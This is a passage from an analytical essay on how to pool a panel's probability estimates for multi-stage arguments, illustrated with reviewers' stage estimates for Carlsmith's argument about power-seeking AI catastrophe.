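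Critics have long complained that linear pooling gives different answers depending on whether a group pools before or after taking in evidence. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) repeats the complaint but adds that this happens at least if the group keeps the same weights throughout. In a staged estimate, the "evidence" is the supposition that the earlier stages have happened. Premise-based linear pooling gives Alice and Bob equal weight both before and after that supposition, and the covariance is the size of the discrepancy between the two answers.

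If all the members gave an event the same probability, none of them predicted it better than the others, so their weights don't change when it occurs. Yang shows that a linear pool then gives the same answer in either order. This agrees with the covariance identity, where the gap is also zero if the members agree at stage one.

*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) arrives at the same weights from a different problem, in which an agent acts for two people with different beliefs and aims. An agent that keeps the two people's weights fixed cannot reach some of the best available policies, meaning those that cannot be improved for one person without making the other worse off. To reach them, the agent has to give more weight, after each observation, to whoever gave that observation the higher probability. If the two people share the same beliefs, the weights do not change.

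The reweighting solves a problem for committees that publish their reasons. Ana and Ben can now announce 50% for the first failure, 50% for the second and 25% for the accident, and a reader who multiplies the stages will get the published total. However, 50% is a poor summary of what they think about the second failure, since their answers average 35%. The 50% figure also depends on their answers about the first failure, so the method is now conclusion-based pooling written out one stage at a time, and is no longer premise-based in Dietrich and List's sense. Whether Aida should lose her influence so quickly depends on accuracy, which can't be settled by algebra.

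Calculating the weights requires each member's full set of answers. Someone who has only a panel's published stage averages cannot calculate the weights, the covariance or the conclusion-based result.

### Why medians have no such formula

Many panels report medians, and for these the covariance says very little about the gap. The following three people make a convenient test.

| | First stage | Second stage | Bottom line |
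|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Hana | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Ivo | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Average | 53% | 53% | 34% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The covariance is about +5 points. Multiplying the stage averages gives 28%, while averaging the bottom lines gives 34%, as the identity requires. Using medians on the same answers reverses the order, since the stage medians multiply to 25% but the median bottom line is 10%.

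If Ivo changes both of his answers from 90% to 60%, the covariance falls from +5 points to just below zero, but every median in the table stays the same. No formula that adds a covariance correction to the stage medians could work, because the correction would have to change while the result did not.

The identity fails for medians because its derivation splits each bottom line into four terms and averages them separately. That works for averages, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but medians don't have this property. For the same reason, reweighting doesn't fix the problem. If the second-stage answers from Gus, Hana and Ivo are weighted by 50, 20 and 90, Ivo has more than half the total weight, so the weighted median is his 90%. Multiplying by the first-stage median of 50% gives 45%, which is even further from 10% than the unweighted 25%.

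Experts asked for a best guess tend to give the value they consider most likely, which is the mode of their beliefs and may differ from the mean. Murray and colleagues call it "statistically unsound" to combine these modes directly across experts and across the factors of a model, because the result corresponds to no relevant feature of the total risk. They instead fit a whole distribution to each expert's best guess and stated range, and sample from it. A product of stage medians is suspect for the same reason. In Gus, Hana and Ivo's panel it is 25%, which is neither the median nor the average of their bottom lines.

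The two routes give the same median in some cases. One is when everyone gives the same figure for the first stage, since multiplying every answer by the same number multiplies the median by it too. Another is when a panel has an odd number of members whose estimates rank in the same order at every stage. The same person then gives the median estimate at each stage, and that person's final estimate is both the median final estimate and the product of the stage medians.

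With the kind of disagreement in this second case, the linear pool's result depends on what the group pools. Suppose Cleo joins Aida and Bjorn and gives 50% at each of the six stages. The median is 1.6%, Cleo's bottom line, whether the group pools the stages or the bottom lines. The linear pool gives 2.2% from the stages and 32% from the bottom lines.

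## Correlation between the premises themselves

Someone who objects that a staged estimate "ignores correlation" may mean any of three things. The events may depend on one another, so that one happening changes the probability of the next. Members who give high figures at one stage may also give high figures at another (covariance across members). Or the members may share errors, perhaps because they all relied on the same article.

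Each of these can occur without the others. Dana, Eli and Fay all thought their two premises were unrelated, yet their answers had a covariance of −7 points. If all the members of a panel give identical answers, the covariance is zero, however strongly the events depend on each other, but the panel may still share an error. If ten people put a stage at 80% because a mistaken article gave that figure, averaging won't remove the mistake, and their agreement will make the figure look better supported than it is. Covariance affects the choice between the two routes, shared errors affect how far to trust either result, and dependence between the events matters even for someone working alone.

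### What separate probabilities leave open

Suppose someone gives A a 60% chance and B a 50% chance, each considered on its own. The probability that both happen is at most 50%, because it can't exceed the probability of B alone. It is at least 10%, because the probability that at least one fails to happen is at most 40% + 50% = 90%. In general, the probability of both lies between P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two probabilities. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.

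| How A and B are related | P(B if A happens) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| They coincide as rarely as possible | 17% | 10% |
| They are independent | 50% | 30% |
| They coincide as often as possible | 83% | 50% |

With more premises, the range can become too wide to be useful. If six premises each have an 80% chance on their own, the probability that all six are true could be anything from zero to 80%. If the premises were independent, it would be 26%.

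### Common causes in an argument about AI

Two premises can be correlated even if neither causes the other. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) describes someone who believes that X and Y have no effect on each other but share a cause, Z. If X and Y share no other cause, they are independent once Z is known. Until then, learning that X happened is evidence about Z, and so about Y. At least three common causes could link the stages of Carlsmith's argument.

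Fast progress in AI is one factor that would raise the probability of several premises at once. The relevant systems would be more likely to be possible by 2070, researchers would have less time to learn how to align them, and governments would have less time to react when a system started to seek power.

Warning shots, failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from, are another source of correlation. Carlsmith's doubts about the power-seeking premise come partly from expecting them. They could also weaken the incentives to deploy such systems and lead to controls that stop later damage from spreading, so an absence of warnings would make several stages more likely. But warnings can also mean that reaching one stage makes the next less likely. A trillion dollars of damage would itself be a warning, and people who had lived through it might take precautions they otherwise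 wouldn't.

The competence of institutions may affect even more of the argument. Competent companies and governments could test systems before release, restrict the dangerous ones and contain an accident early. Suppose a simplified argument has two premises, that developers release a dangerous system and that the authorities are unable to contain an accident. Someone who thinks institutions are equally likely to be weak or competent might give each premise an 80% chance if they are weak and 20% if they are competent, and see no other link between the two. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall. The chance of both is 64% with weak institutions and 4% with competent ones, which averages to 34%. Multiplying 50% by 50% would give 25%.

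### Conditional answers already include the dependence

The person in this example can reach 34% without a separate correction for correlation. If developers have released a dangerous system, the chance that institutions are weak rises from 50% to 80% by Bayes' rule. The second premise then has a probability of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, so the probability of both premises is 50% × 68% = 34%.

Raising this total to allow for correlation would count the weak institutions twice, because the dependence has already raised the result from 25% to 34%. Applying that factor of 1.36 again would give 46%. The opposite mistake is to use the second premise's unconditional probability of 50% instead of its probability given the first premise, which leaves out the dependence and produces 25%.

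The error from using unconditional probabilities grows with the number of stages. If institutions affected six premises in the same way, the correct conditional probabilities would be 50%, 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%, and their product would be 13%. Using the unconditional 50% for all six gives 1.6%. The total is too low here because the premises are positively correlated. Where an early disaster mainly leads to precautions, the same mistake makes the total too high.

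Some respondents may remember to suppose the first premise but still ignore the second premise's dependence on it. Bradley and colleagues distinguish two ways of supposing that something is true. On the evidential reading, people imagine learning that it is true and revise their other beliefs to match. On the causal reading, they imagine an outside intervention making it true, which gives them no evidence about its usual causes. If an intervention forced the release of a dangerous system, institutions would still have a 50% chance of being weak, and the probability of the second premise would stay at 50%. The chain rule needs the evidential answer, 68%. A question that begins "Suppose that developers have released a dangerous system" could prompt either reading, so it would be safer to ask respondents to imagine learning of the release.

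Careful conditioning makes each member's product correct given that member's own beliefs. It does not remove the covariance across members, because even among people who condition perfectly, some can give higher estimates than others at every stage.

### How averaging removes an agreed independence

Now suppose that two people each regard A and B as independent. One gives each event a 20% probability and the other gives each 80%. Their conclusions are 4% and 64%, and the linear pool of these is 34%. The pooled premises are 50% each and multiply to 25%.

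The numbers are the same as in the example about institutions, but here the uncertainty is about whom to believe. If A happens, the pooled probability of B rises from 50% to 68%, because the person who gave A 80% gains credibility. As with Dana, Eli and Fay, the linear pool makes the events dependent although nobody thinks they are.

*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) traces the effect to the statistician Yule in 1903. Bradley and colleagues work out when it occurs, using the example of an aid agency that consults two experts about famine. Both experts think that drought and political instability together cause famine, and that the two are independent of each other. If the agency averages the experts' probabilities with equal weights, drought and instability remain independent only if the experts agree on the probability of at least one of them. The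 covariance between two members' answers is zero under the same condition.

### Should a group preserve it?

Robert Laddaga argued in 1977 that averaging has a serious defect because it can lose an independence that every member of the group accepts. He was criticizing the philosopher Keith Lehrer's proposal that groups take weighted averages, with weights based on how members rate one another's expertise. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, quote Laddaga's reason: "prior theoretical concerns usually determine which events are considered independent". On this view, independence is part of the members' theory of how the world works, and is often what they are surest of.

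Lehrer and Wagner reply with a theorem about groups assigning probabilities to at least three mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must occur. It assumes that the group's probability for each outcome depends only on the members' probabilities for that outcome, and that the group gives an outcome zero if every member does. Only weighted averages meet both conditions, the second of which Laddaga accepted. If the group must also treat events as independent whenever all its members do, the average must give one member all the weight.

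Two members are enough to show why the weights cannot help. If one has weight w and the other has the rest, the gap between the pooled conclusion and the product of the pooled premises is

w × (1 − w) × (difference over A) × (difference over B)

When they disagree about both events, the gap disappears only if w is 0 or 1.

Since one requirement has to be dropped, Lehrer and Wagner drop the one that pooling preserve independence, because they think independence is often a numerical coincidence. Their example is a race in which four horses are equally likely to win. The chance that the winner is horse a or b is 50%, and so is the chance that it is b or c. Both statements are true only if b wins, which has a 25% chance. Since 25% is 50% times 50%, the statements are independent, but nobody who set the odds would care about that or want a group to preserve it.

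The example counts against a rule that preserves every independence, but it doesn't cover the cases Laddaga had in mind. Lehrer and Wagner concede in a note that independence can matter, for instance in repeated trials, where averaging can produce "puzzling anomalies". Some of these anomalies are less puzzling than they look. Suppose two people agree that the tosses of a coin are independent, but one thinks it lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. The linear pool gives two heads a 34% chance. Someone who doesn't know which of them is right should accept that figure, because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads. With drought and political instability, however, an expert who is right about rainfall is not much more likely to be right about politics, so an agency has little reason to let a drought change its view of the experts' political forecasts.

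Other pooling rules do not always avoid the problem. For the two people at 20% and 80%, the normalised geometric pool gives each of the four combinations of outcomes 25%, so A and B remain independent. Pennock and Wellman note that this pool always preserves independence when there are only two events. It can break independence if a third event depends on both of them.

Suppose two members each give A and B a 50% chance and regard them as independent. They also agree about a third event, C, except when A and B both happen, in which case one gives C 90% and the other 10%. Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of their probabilities for each combination of outcomes. The geometric mean of two unequal numbers is below their average, so the combinations they disagree about lose weight. After normalising, the probability that A and B both happen falls from 25% to 17%. A and B each fall to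 44%, and they are no longer independent, since independence would put the chance of both at 20%. Pooling has changed the probabilities of A and B even though the members disagreed only about C.

Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved in the 1980s that this difficulty is widespread. As Pennock and Wellman summarise the theorem, it covers any rule under which the group's relative probabilities for two outcomes depend only on what the members think of those two. With five or more possible outcomes, no such rule can preserve every agreed independence unless it follows a single member. The geometric pool can succeed with two yes-or-no premises because they have only four combinations, but three premises have eight, so the theorem applies.

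Genest and Wagner concluded that groups should not try to preserve independence. Pennock and Wellman tested a weaker requirement, which covers only independence between the listed events themselves and so excludes coincidences like the one in the horse race. They found that no rule can meet even this requirement if it must also adopt any opinion that all the members share in full. Without that condition, a rule can meet the requirement by ignoring the members' opinions and giving every combination of events the same probability.

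Bradley and colleagues accept the theorem but reject Genest and Wagner's conclusion. They think a group should preserve an independence when its members accept it because they agree about what causes what. The group can't tell from its members' probabilities alone whether they agree about the causes. Two experts may both say that X and Y are independent once Z is known, one because X causes Z and Z causes Y, the other because Y causes Z and Z causes X.

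A group can partly avoid the impossibility result by deciding beforehand which independences matter. In *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, Wagner (2009) proposed ways to preserve those that are "epistemically significant". In the 2011 journal version, Wagner reports a natural method for keeping any fixed, finite list of variables independent. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) suggests a similar axiom, under which a pool must preserve only a stated factorization of the joint probability. Laddaga's objection is most persuasive in this limited form, because a panel can usually name the few independences it has reasons for.

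### Agreeing on the structure before the numbers

A group can state those reasons in a Bayesian network. Arrows run to each event from its parents, the events that directly influence it. A table gives the event's probability for every combination of its parents' outcomes. If the group assumes no independence between the stages of an argument, every stage has arrows from all the earlier ones.

A group can pool each probability table separately and then multiply the results, which for a staged argument is premise-based aggregation. Pennock and Wellman show that the result can depend on which event comes first. The table gives their example with rounded answers.

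| | First member | Second member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| B, if A happens | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| B, if A does not happen | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| B | 56% | 70% | 63% |
| A, if B happens | 14% | 91% | 53% |
| A and B | 8% | 64% | 36% |

Starting with A gives 50% × 60% = 30%. Starting with B gives 63% × 53%, or 33%. Pooling the conclusions gives 36% in either order. The members' beliefs are the same in both orders. Pennock and Wellman prove that no pooling rule, averaging or otherwise, can always produce the same result in every order if it pools each table separately, adopts unanimous opinions and gives no member total control.

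This is less troubling if the stages have a natural order in time, but some of Carlsmith's do not. His six-stage version puts strong incentives at 80% and alignment difficulty, given those incentives, at 40%, which multiply to 32%. Someone who asked about alignment difficulty first could use the 35% from his three-stage version, and would then have to put strong incentives at 91% to get the same result. One person can reach 32% in either order, but a panel that pooled each stage could get a different total after swapping the two questions.

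Pennock and Wellman's positive result is that the geometric pool preserves a Markov network if all the members accept the same one. A Markov network connects events with lines instead of arrows, and each event is independent of everything else once the outcomes of its direct neighbours are known. To turn a Bayesian network into a Markov network, a modeller has to draw a line between any two parents of the same event. That line allows A and B to become dependent, as they did in the example with C. According to *Graphical Models for Groups*, such networks help a group only under restrictive conditions.

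Bradley and colleagues instead settle the causal network before pooling any numbers. In another version of the famine case, the experts first decide which of four variables (rainfall, crop yields, political conflict and famine) directly influence which others. Then they pool each conditional probability separately, using linear or geometric pooling, and multiply the results. If the agreed network has no link between drought and instability, the two remain independent after pooling. For the two people at 20% and 80%, the result is 25%.

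Voting on each causal link separately can produce a version of the discursive dilemma. Suppose one expert thinks that poor crop yields cause famine and famine causes conflict. Another thinks that famine causes conflict and conflict reduces crop yields. A third thinks that conflict reduces crop yields and poor yields cause famine. Each link has a two-to-one majority, so the group's network contains a circle, although no expert's does. Bradley and colleagues prove that, with three or more variables, no rule for combining the experts' networks can always avoid circles while treating every possible link impartially and not making any one expert a dictator.

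If the members agree on which events come first, the problem disappears, because no link can then point backwards in time. If they don't, the group can require a larger majority for each link, which with four variables means more than three-quarters of the members. But a threshold that high may remove links that most members believe in. Even a simple majority vote can lose a point on which everyone agrees. If all the members think that V leads to W, but each names a different intermediate step, every link they propose may fall short of a majority.

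The method has practical advantages. In the famine example, a full set of probabilities for four yes-or-no variables would require 15 numbers from each expert, some for awkward combinations such as high rainfall with low yields, little conflict and famine. Bradley and colleagues' illustrative network needs only nine, and each concerns a single event. The group can also give the climatologist more weight on rainfall and the political scientist more weight on conflict. A linear pool of bottom lines can't reflect these differences, because each member has one weight for the whole argument. This is a good reason to pool premises when the stages require different expertise.

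The main danger is that a missing link makes the group treat the premises as independent. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that a high voting threshold can leave a network with too few links, even if the members believe in many. Omitting a common cause from a staged estimate could have the same effect. If the panel in the institutions example left out institutions and drew no link between the two premises, its estimate would be 25% instead of 34%.

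Including the common cause as its own step can also remove the gap between pooling premises and pooling conclusions. Suppose two members agree that each of two premises has an 80% chance of being true if institutions are weak and a 20% chance if they are competent, with no other link between the premises. They disagree only about whether institutions are weak, which one thinks is 90% likely and the other 10%. Their probabilities that both premises are true are therefore 58% and 10%, which average 34%. If the panel asks members only about the two premises, their answers average 50% for the first and 58% for the second given the first, which multiply to 29%. If it first asks whether institutions are weak, their answers average 50%. The members agree about everything that follows, so pooling the premises also gives 34%.

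## Whether one pooling rule can make the two routes agree

In the last example, a question about institutions made the two routes give the same result only because the members agreed about everything else. A more general remedy would be a pooling rule that makes the routes agree whatever the members' answers are.

Without such a rule, a group that uses figures from both routes can be certain to lose money. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Bill and Sue bet jointly on a coin toss and the weather, which they regard as unrelated. Bill puts heads at 25% and rain at 70%, while Sue puts heads at 60% and rain at 40%. For two of the four combinations they average their final estimates, which gives 20.75% for heads with rain and 23.25% for tails without rain. For the other two they multiply their averaged figures for the coin and the weather, which gives 31.6% for tails with rain and 19.1% for heads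 without rain. The four prices add up to only 94.75%, so a bookmaker can pay them $947.50 for bets that return $1,000 on each combination, and collect $1,000 whatever happens. Elkin and Pettigrew take this as a reason to want pooling to preserve independence that the group agrees on. But Bill and Sue would have avoided the sure loss by using either route for all four prices, so the example mainly shows the danger of mixing the two.

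### When the order of pooling and multiplying makes no difference

Suppose a panel has two members. They give the first stage x₁ and x₂, and the second stage, given the first, y₁ and y₂. The two routes agree if the pooling formula F satisfies

F(x₁y₁, x₂y₂) = F(x₁, x₂) × F(y₁, y₂)

for every possible set of answers. Two mild conditions are also needed. Raising a member's answer must never lower the group's figure, and if both members give the same answer, the group must give it too.

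Any pair of answers (x₁, x₂) is (x₁, 1) multiplied by (1, x₂), so the equation gives F(x₁, x₂) = F(x₁, 1) × F(1, x₂). The group's figure is therefore some function g of the first member's answer multiplied by some function h of the second's.

If the second member answers 100% at both stages, the equation becomes g(xy) = g(x) × g(y), which tightly restricts g. Suppose g turns 50% into 70.7%. It must then turn 25% into 70.7% × 70.7%, or 50%, and 12.5% into 35.4%. It must also turn 70.7% into 84.1%, because 70.7% squared is 50% and 84.1% squared is 70.7%. Each result is the square root of the original figure. Continuing in this way fixes g at points as close together as we like, and since g never falls as its input rises, it must be the square root everywhere. If g turned 50% into a different figure, the power could be different, so in general g(x) = x^w, and likewise h(x) = x^v, where neither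 w nor v is negative.

When both members answer x, the group's figure is x^(w + v), which equals x only if w + v = 1. So

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁^w × x₂^(1 − w)

This is the weighted geometric mean of the members' probabilities, and the same argument works for larger panels. Without the condition about raising an answer, the equation has other solutions, but they are too erratic to be useful.

Using a different formula for each stage would not help, provided that every formula gives 100% when everyone says 100%. If everyone gives the second stage 100%, each person's total equals their first-stage estimate. The pooled total must then equal the pooled first stage, so both must use the same formula. The same argument with the stages swapped shows that the second stage must use that formula too.

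### An event and its opposite

The group's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. A weighted geometric mean is never higher than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the two are equal only if all the numbers that carry weight are equal. The pooled probability of the event is therefore at most the weighted average of the members' answers, and the pooled probability of its opposite is at most the weighted average of what remains. Those two averages add up to exactly 1, so

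x₁^w × x₂^(1 − w) + (1 − x₁)^w × (1 − x₂)^(1 − w) ≤ 1

By Hölder's inequality, the total is less than 1 whenever the members disagree and both have some weight. A pooling rule has to work when members disagree, so the only one left is to copy one member's estimates.

The shortfall is large for Aida and Bjorn, who give 10% and 99% at each of six stages. The geometric mean of their answers is 31.5% at each stage, and six of those multiply to 0.1%. Their final probabilities of catastrophe, one in a million and 94%, also have a geometric mean of 0.1%, so the two routes agree. But their probabilities of no catastrophe are almost 100% and about 6%, which have a geometric mean of only 24%. The pooled probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe therefore add up to about 24% instead of 100%.

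The usual remedy is to rescale the figures so that they add up to 100%, but the result then depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities. It could use two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, or seven, one for stopping at each of the six stages and one for reaching catastrophe.

| Geometric mean of Aida's and Bjorn's figures | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Not rescaled | 0.1% | 24% |
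| Rescaled over two outcomes | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Rescaled over seven endings | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The chance of catastrophe is higher with seven endings because Aida and Bjorn disagree about where the path would stop. For example, Aida gives a 90% chance that it stops at the first stage, and Bjorn gives 1%. Pooling the six safe endings separately and adding them up gives 14% before rescaling, instead of 24%, so catastrophe gets a larger share of the total. The two routes also no longer agree, since the seven-ending version gives the first stage a 32% chance, whereas pooling each stage alone, with rescaling, gave 77% per stage and 21% overall.

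Rescaling can even change a probability that everyone agrees on. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Rodrigo and Stefan both give no rain a 50% chance. Rodrigo gives heavy rain one chance in six and light rain one in three, and Stefan does the reverse. If they pool the three outcomes geometrically and rescale, the chance of no rain rises to about 51%.

### Which requirement to drop

Norman Dalkey published an impossibility theorem of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1972. Abramson's *Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, a paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that arithmetic averages add correctly for mutually exclusive events but don't multiply correctly for independent ones, while geometric means do the reverse.

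Dalkey responded with what he called the Emerson Principle, after Emerson's remark about "a foolish consistency". It holds that a method's performance matters at least as much as its consistency, and Dalkey used it to justify scoring forecasters on their accuracy. Scoring is sensible for weather forecasts but hard to apply to forecasts of an existential catastrophe, because nobody could score them after the catastrophe happened.

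A reply to Dalkey, *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates*, rejects his assumption that the group's figure depends only on the members' figures and not on which event they are judging. Without that assumption, the two routes can agree. A panel could use the geometric mean for the probability that a stage happens and assign the remainder to the probability that it doesn't. Both routes would then give Aida and Bjorn 0.1% for catastrophe and 99.9% for no catastrophe. But the panel could equally have applied the geometric mean to "no catastrophe", which gives 24% and leaves 76% for catastrophe. The members' opinions give no reason to prefer either version, so the answer depends on how the question is worded.

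Christian Genest reached a similar impossibility result in 1984 for groups that pool complete sets of opinions. A linear pool with fixed weights gives an event the same probability however detailed the pooled opinions are, but its results depend on whether the group pools before or after taking in evidence. Staged estimates need a rule whose results depend on neither, because the final figure is the probability of a single event and the stage figures are probabilities revised on the assumption that earlier stages have happened. Pennock and Wellman report that Genest proved no such rule can also preserve unanimous opinions without simply following one member.

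Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, argue that a group should revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, as an individual should, because otherwise a bookmaker could exploit it. A linear pool can follow Bayes' rule if its weights shift towards the members who gave the new information a higher probability. Elkin and Pettigrew find this shift reasonable, since those members now have the better track record. But this is the same reweighting that made Ana's and Ben's stage figures multiply to 25%, and it means the pooled figure for a stage no longer depends only on the answers for that stage.

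Elkin and Pettigrew also consider having a group report the set of its members' opinions instead of a single number. This is the only method they discuss that meets all the conditions on their list. The group has to keep each member's answers together, though, because combining the ranges stage by stage can still give a different result from pooling the conclusions. Dana, Eli and Fay's answers range from 10% to 90% for each premise, and multiplying the ends of those ranges gives 1% to 81%, but their conclusions range from 9% to 81%. Elkin and Pettigrew acknowledge that a set of opinions can also be too wide to guide a decision, since one extreme member can make it run from 1% to 99%. For Aida and Bjorn, it would run from one in a million to 94%.

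### What Dietrich and List require of the premises

Dietrich and List ask which pooling rules are possible if the group pools each premise separately, a condition they call independence on premises. They do not try to make the two routes agree.

Dietrich and List also require the group to preserve some kinds of unanimous certainty. In its strongest form, this requirement covers every event, including complicated combinations. They consider weaker forms because agreement about a combination can be spurious if people don't agree on what lies behind it. If the premises are connected in certain ways, the group must use a linear pool with the same weights for every premise. The weaker the requirement about certainty, the more closely the premises must be connected for this result to hold.

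| If all members are certain of this, the group must be too | Connections among the premises that force a linear pool |
|---|---|
| Any event | There are at least three premises, and they can't be arranged (with some negated if necessary) so that each implies the next |
| One premise, given another | Three or more premises or their negations contradict one another, but removing any one of them would remove the contradiction |
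| A single premise | Chains of implication lead from every premise or negation to every other, and some three or more of them are mutually exclusive and cover all the possibilities |

Three logically unrelated premises, A, B and C, show why the strongest requirement has this effect. Suppose every member is certain that A and B either both happen or both fail to happen. Each member then gives A and B the same probability, and the group must do so too, so it has to pool them by the same formula. Now suppose instead that every member is certain that A and B never happen together, and that C happens exactly when one of them does. Each member's probability for C is then the sum of their probabilities for A and B. The pooling formula, which we can call D, must therefore satisfy

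D(x₁ + y₁, x₂ + y₂) = D(x₁, x₂) + D(y₁, y₂)

This is the earlier equation with addition in place of multiplication, and its solutions are weighted sums instead of weighted products. The weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the group would not assign probability 1 to an event that every member considers certain.

The result rules out giving experts more weight on the premises they know best, which was one of the attractions of pooling premises. This is a serious loss, and the argument for the result depends on opinions that real panel members may never hold. For example, if all the members see rainfall and politics as separate matters, the panel will never face the case in which everyone is certain that the two go together. Dietrich and List describe weights that vary with expertise as plausible, and reject them only because the resulting probabilities may fail to add up.

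Linear pooling of the premises does not make the two routes agree either. If the group multiplies the averages, the result still differs from the pooled conclusion by the covariance across members.

Dietrich and List find that a linear pool lets every member have some influence, whereas yes-or-no votes on connected premises can leave one person with all the power. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, show that this advantage of pooling depends on the group's conclusions also being probabilities. They consider groups whose members give probabilities but which must accept or not accept each proposition. Suppose that each verdict depends only on the members' probabilities for that proposition, and that the group accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted. If the propositions are connected closely enough, the group can accept a proposition only when every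 member of some fixed subgroup gives it 100%. If the rule treats all members alike, that subgroup is the whole panel, so a panel that unanimously gave a proposition 99% would not accept it.

### Whether conditional stages count as premises

Dietrich and List's premises are events, but the stages in Carlsmith's model have conditional probabilities, and in general a conditional probability is not the probability of any event. Suppose there were an event C that always had the same probability as "the second failure, given the first". Ana would give C 60% and Ben would give it 10%. Someone who thinks Ana and Ben are equally likely to be right averages their probabilities for every event, and so gives C 35%. But that person also gives the first failure 50% and both failures 25%, and therefore gives the second failure 50% given the first. C would have to be both 35% and 50% likely, so no such event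 exists. The theorems about premises therefore don't apply directly to a panel's conditional answers.

The panel could restate each stage as an event in its own right, as Thorstad does. Dietrich and List's approach would then apply, but the panel would also need estimates of how the stages are correlated, which a conditional questionnaire doesn't provide.

Another option is to treat the link between two stages as a premise. Dietrich and List allow this for some statements of the form "if p then q", such as the claim that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming. In their main example, one premise is that carbon dioxide is above some threshold, and another is that a mechanism exists by which levels above the threshold leave the Arctic free of ice in summer. But the probability that a mechanism exists is not a conditional probability, since someone could doubt the mechanism and still expect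 an ice-free Arctic if carbon dioxide is high, because of other causes of warming. Reading "if p then q" as "either p is false or q is true" would be even less suitable. Ben gives the second failure a 10% chance if the first happens, but he gives an 82% chance to the statement that either the first doesn't happen or the second does.

The panel could also use cumulative events, where the first event is that the first stage happens, the second is that the first two stages happen, and so on. Their probabilities are the running products, which the questionnaire already provides. Standard pooling theory assumes that members have a probability for every combination of events, which Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, point out is not always realistic. Cumulative events require fewer probabilities. However, each event implies the one before it, so they lack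 the connections that would force a linear pool, and other rules remain possible, including the geometric rule that gave Aida and Bjorn 0.1%. A more serious difficulty is that the last cumulative event is the catastrophe itself. Independence on premises would then require the group to base its total only on the members' own totals, which is conclusion-based aggregation.

Another difficulty is that there is no formal test for whether an event is basic. Someone could treat "rain" and "rain and heat either both occur or neither does" as basic, and define "heat" in terms of those two. Dietrich and List suggest counting an event as basic if a natural language can express it without words like "and" or "or", but this depends on the choice of language. As a fallback, they define a premise as any event whose collective probability should depend only on the members' probabilities for it. This makes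 the axiom true by definition but, as they admit, gives no guidance about which events qualify.

A panel could extend this definition to its conditional stages and pool each stage separately, which Pennock and Wellman call family aggregation. The panel would then need its own reason to think that Aida's and Bjorn's answers at the first stage have no bearing on whom to believe at the second stage.

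## What three panels' numbers show

We need data to tell whether real forecasters resemble Aida and Bjorn, with one person giving higher estimates at every stage. Three panels answered versions of Carlsmith's questions between 2021 and 2023: reviewers of his report, a group of superforecasters, and readers of several online forums. Their answers show how a group's figures combine, but they are not current estimates of the risk.

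### Nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report

A public table records twelve reviewers' numerical estimates for the argument. Nine gave figures for all six stages. Each also stated an overall probability, which did not have to equal the product of those figures.

| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
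| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
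| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Average | 62% | 67% | 52% | 58% | 53% | 84% | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| Median | 65% | 80% | 65% | 63% | 50% | 90% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Multiplying the six stage averages gives 5.6%. Averaging the nine products gives 11.2%, twice as much, and averaging the stated totals gives 13.6%.

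The difference between 5.6% and 11.2% comes from covariance across members, since both figures use the same 54 answers and the same kind of average. The further rise to 13.6% comes almost entirely from Kokotajlo, whose stage figures multiply to 44% but who put the overall probability at 65%. One of his objections to the report was that multiplying many stages can make a total too low. The other eight reviewers' products average 7.1% and their stated totals average 7.2%, so most of them probably got their totals by multiplying their stage figures.

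The table leaves out three reviewers. Soares divided the argument differently, giving 85% to the first stage, 95% to something like alignment difficulty given only that stage, and 95% to catastrophe given both, for a total above 77%. Wallace gave no figure for the last stage and put the total at 2%. A second anonymous reviewer gave no figure for alignment difficulty and put the total below 0.001%.

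Conclusion-based aggregation can include all three. With Soares counted as 77% and the anonymous reviewer as zero, the average stated total rises from 13.6% to 16.8%, while the median falls from 3.5% to about 2.8%. Premise-based aggregation could use Wallace's five answers, which would barely change its result (5.5% instead of 5.6%). But it has to leave out Soares, the reviewer with the highest total, because he merged stages instead of using the questionnaire's six steps.

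### Where the reviewers' disagreement runs across stages

Following the two calculations one stage at a time shows where they separate.

| After this stage | Product of the stage averages | Average of the reviewers' running products |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Incentives | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| Alignment difficulty | 21.7% | 24.4% |
| Power-seeking | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| Disempowerment | 6.7% | 11.9% |
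| Catastrophe | 5.6% | 11.2% |

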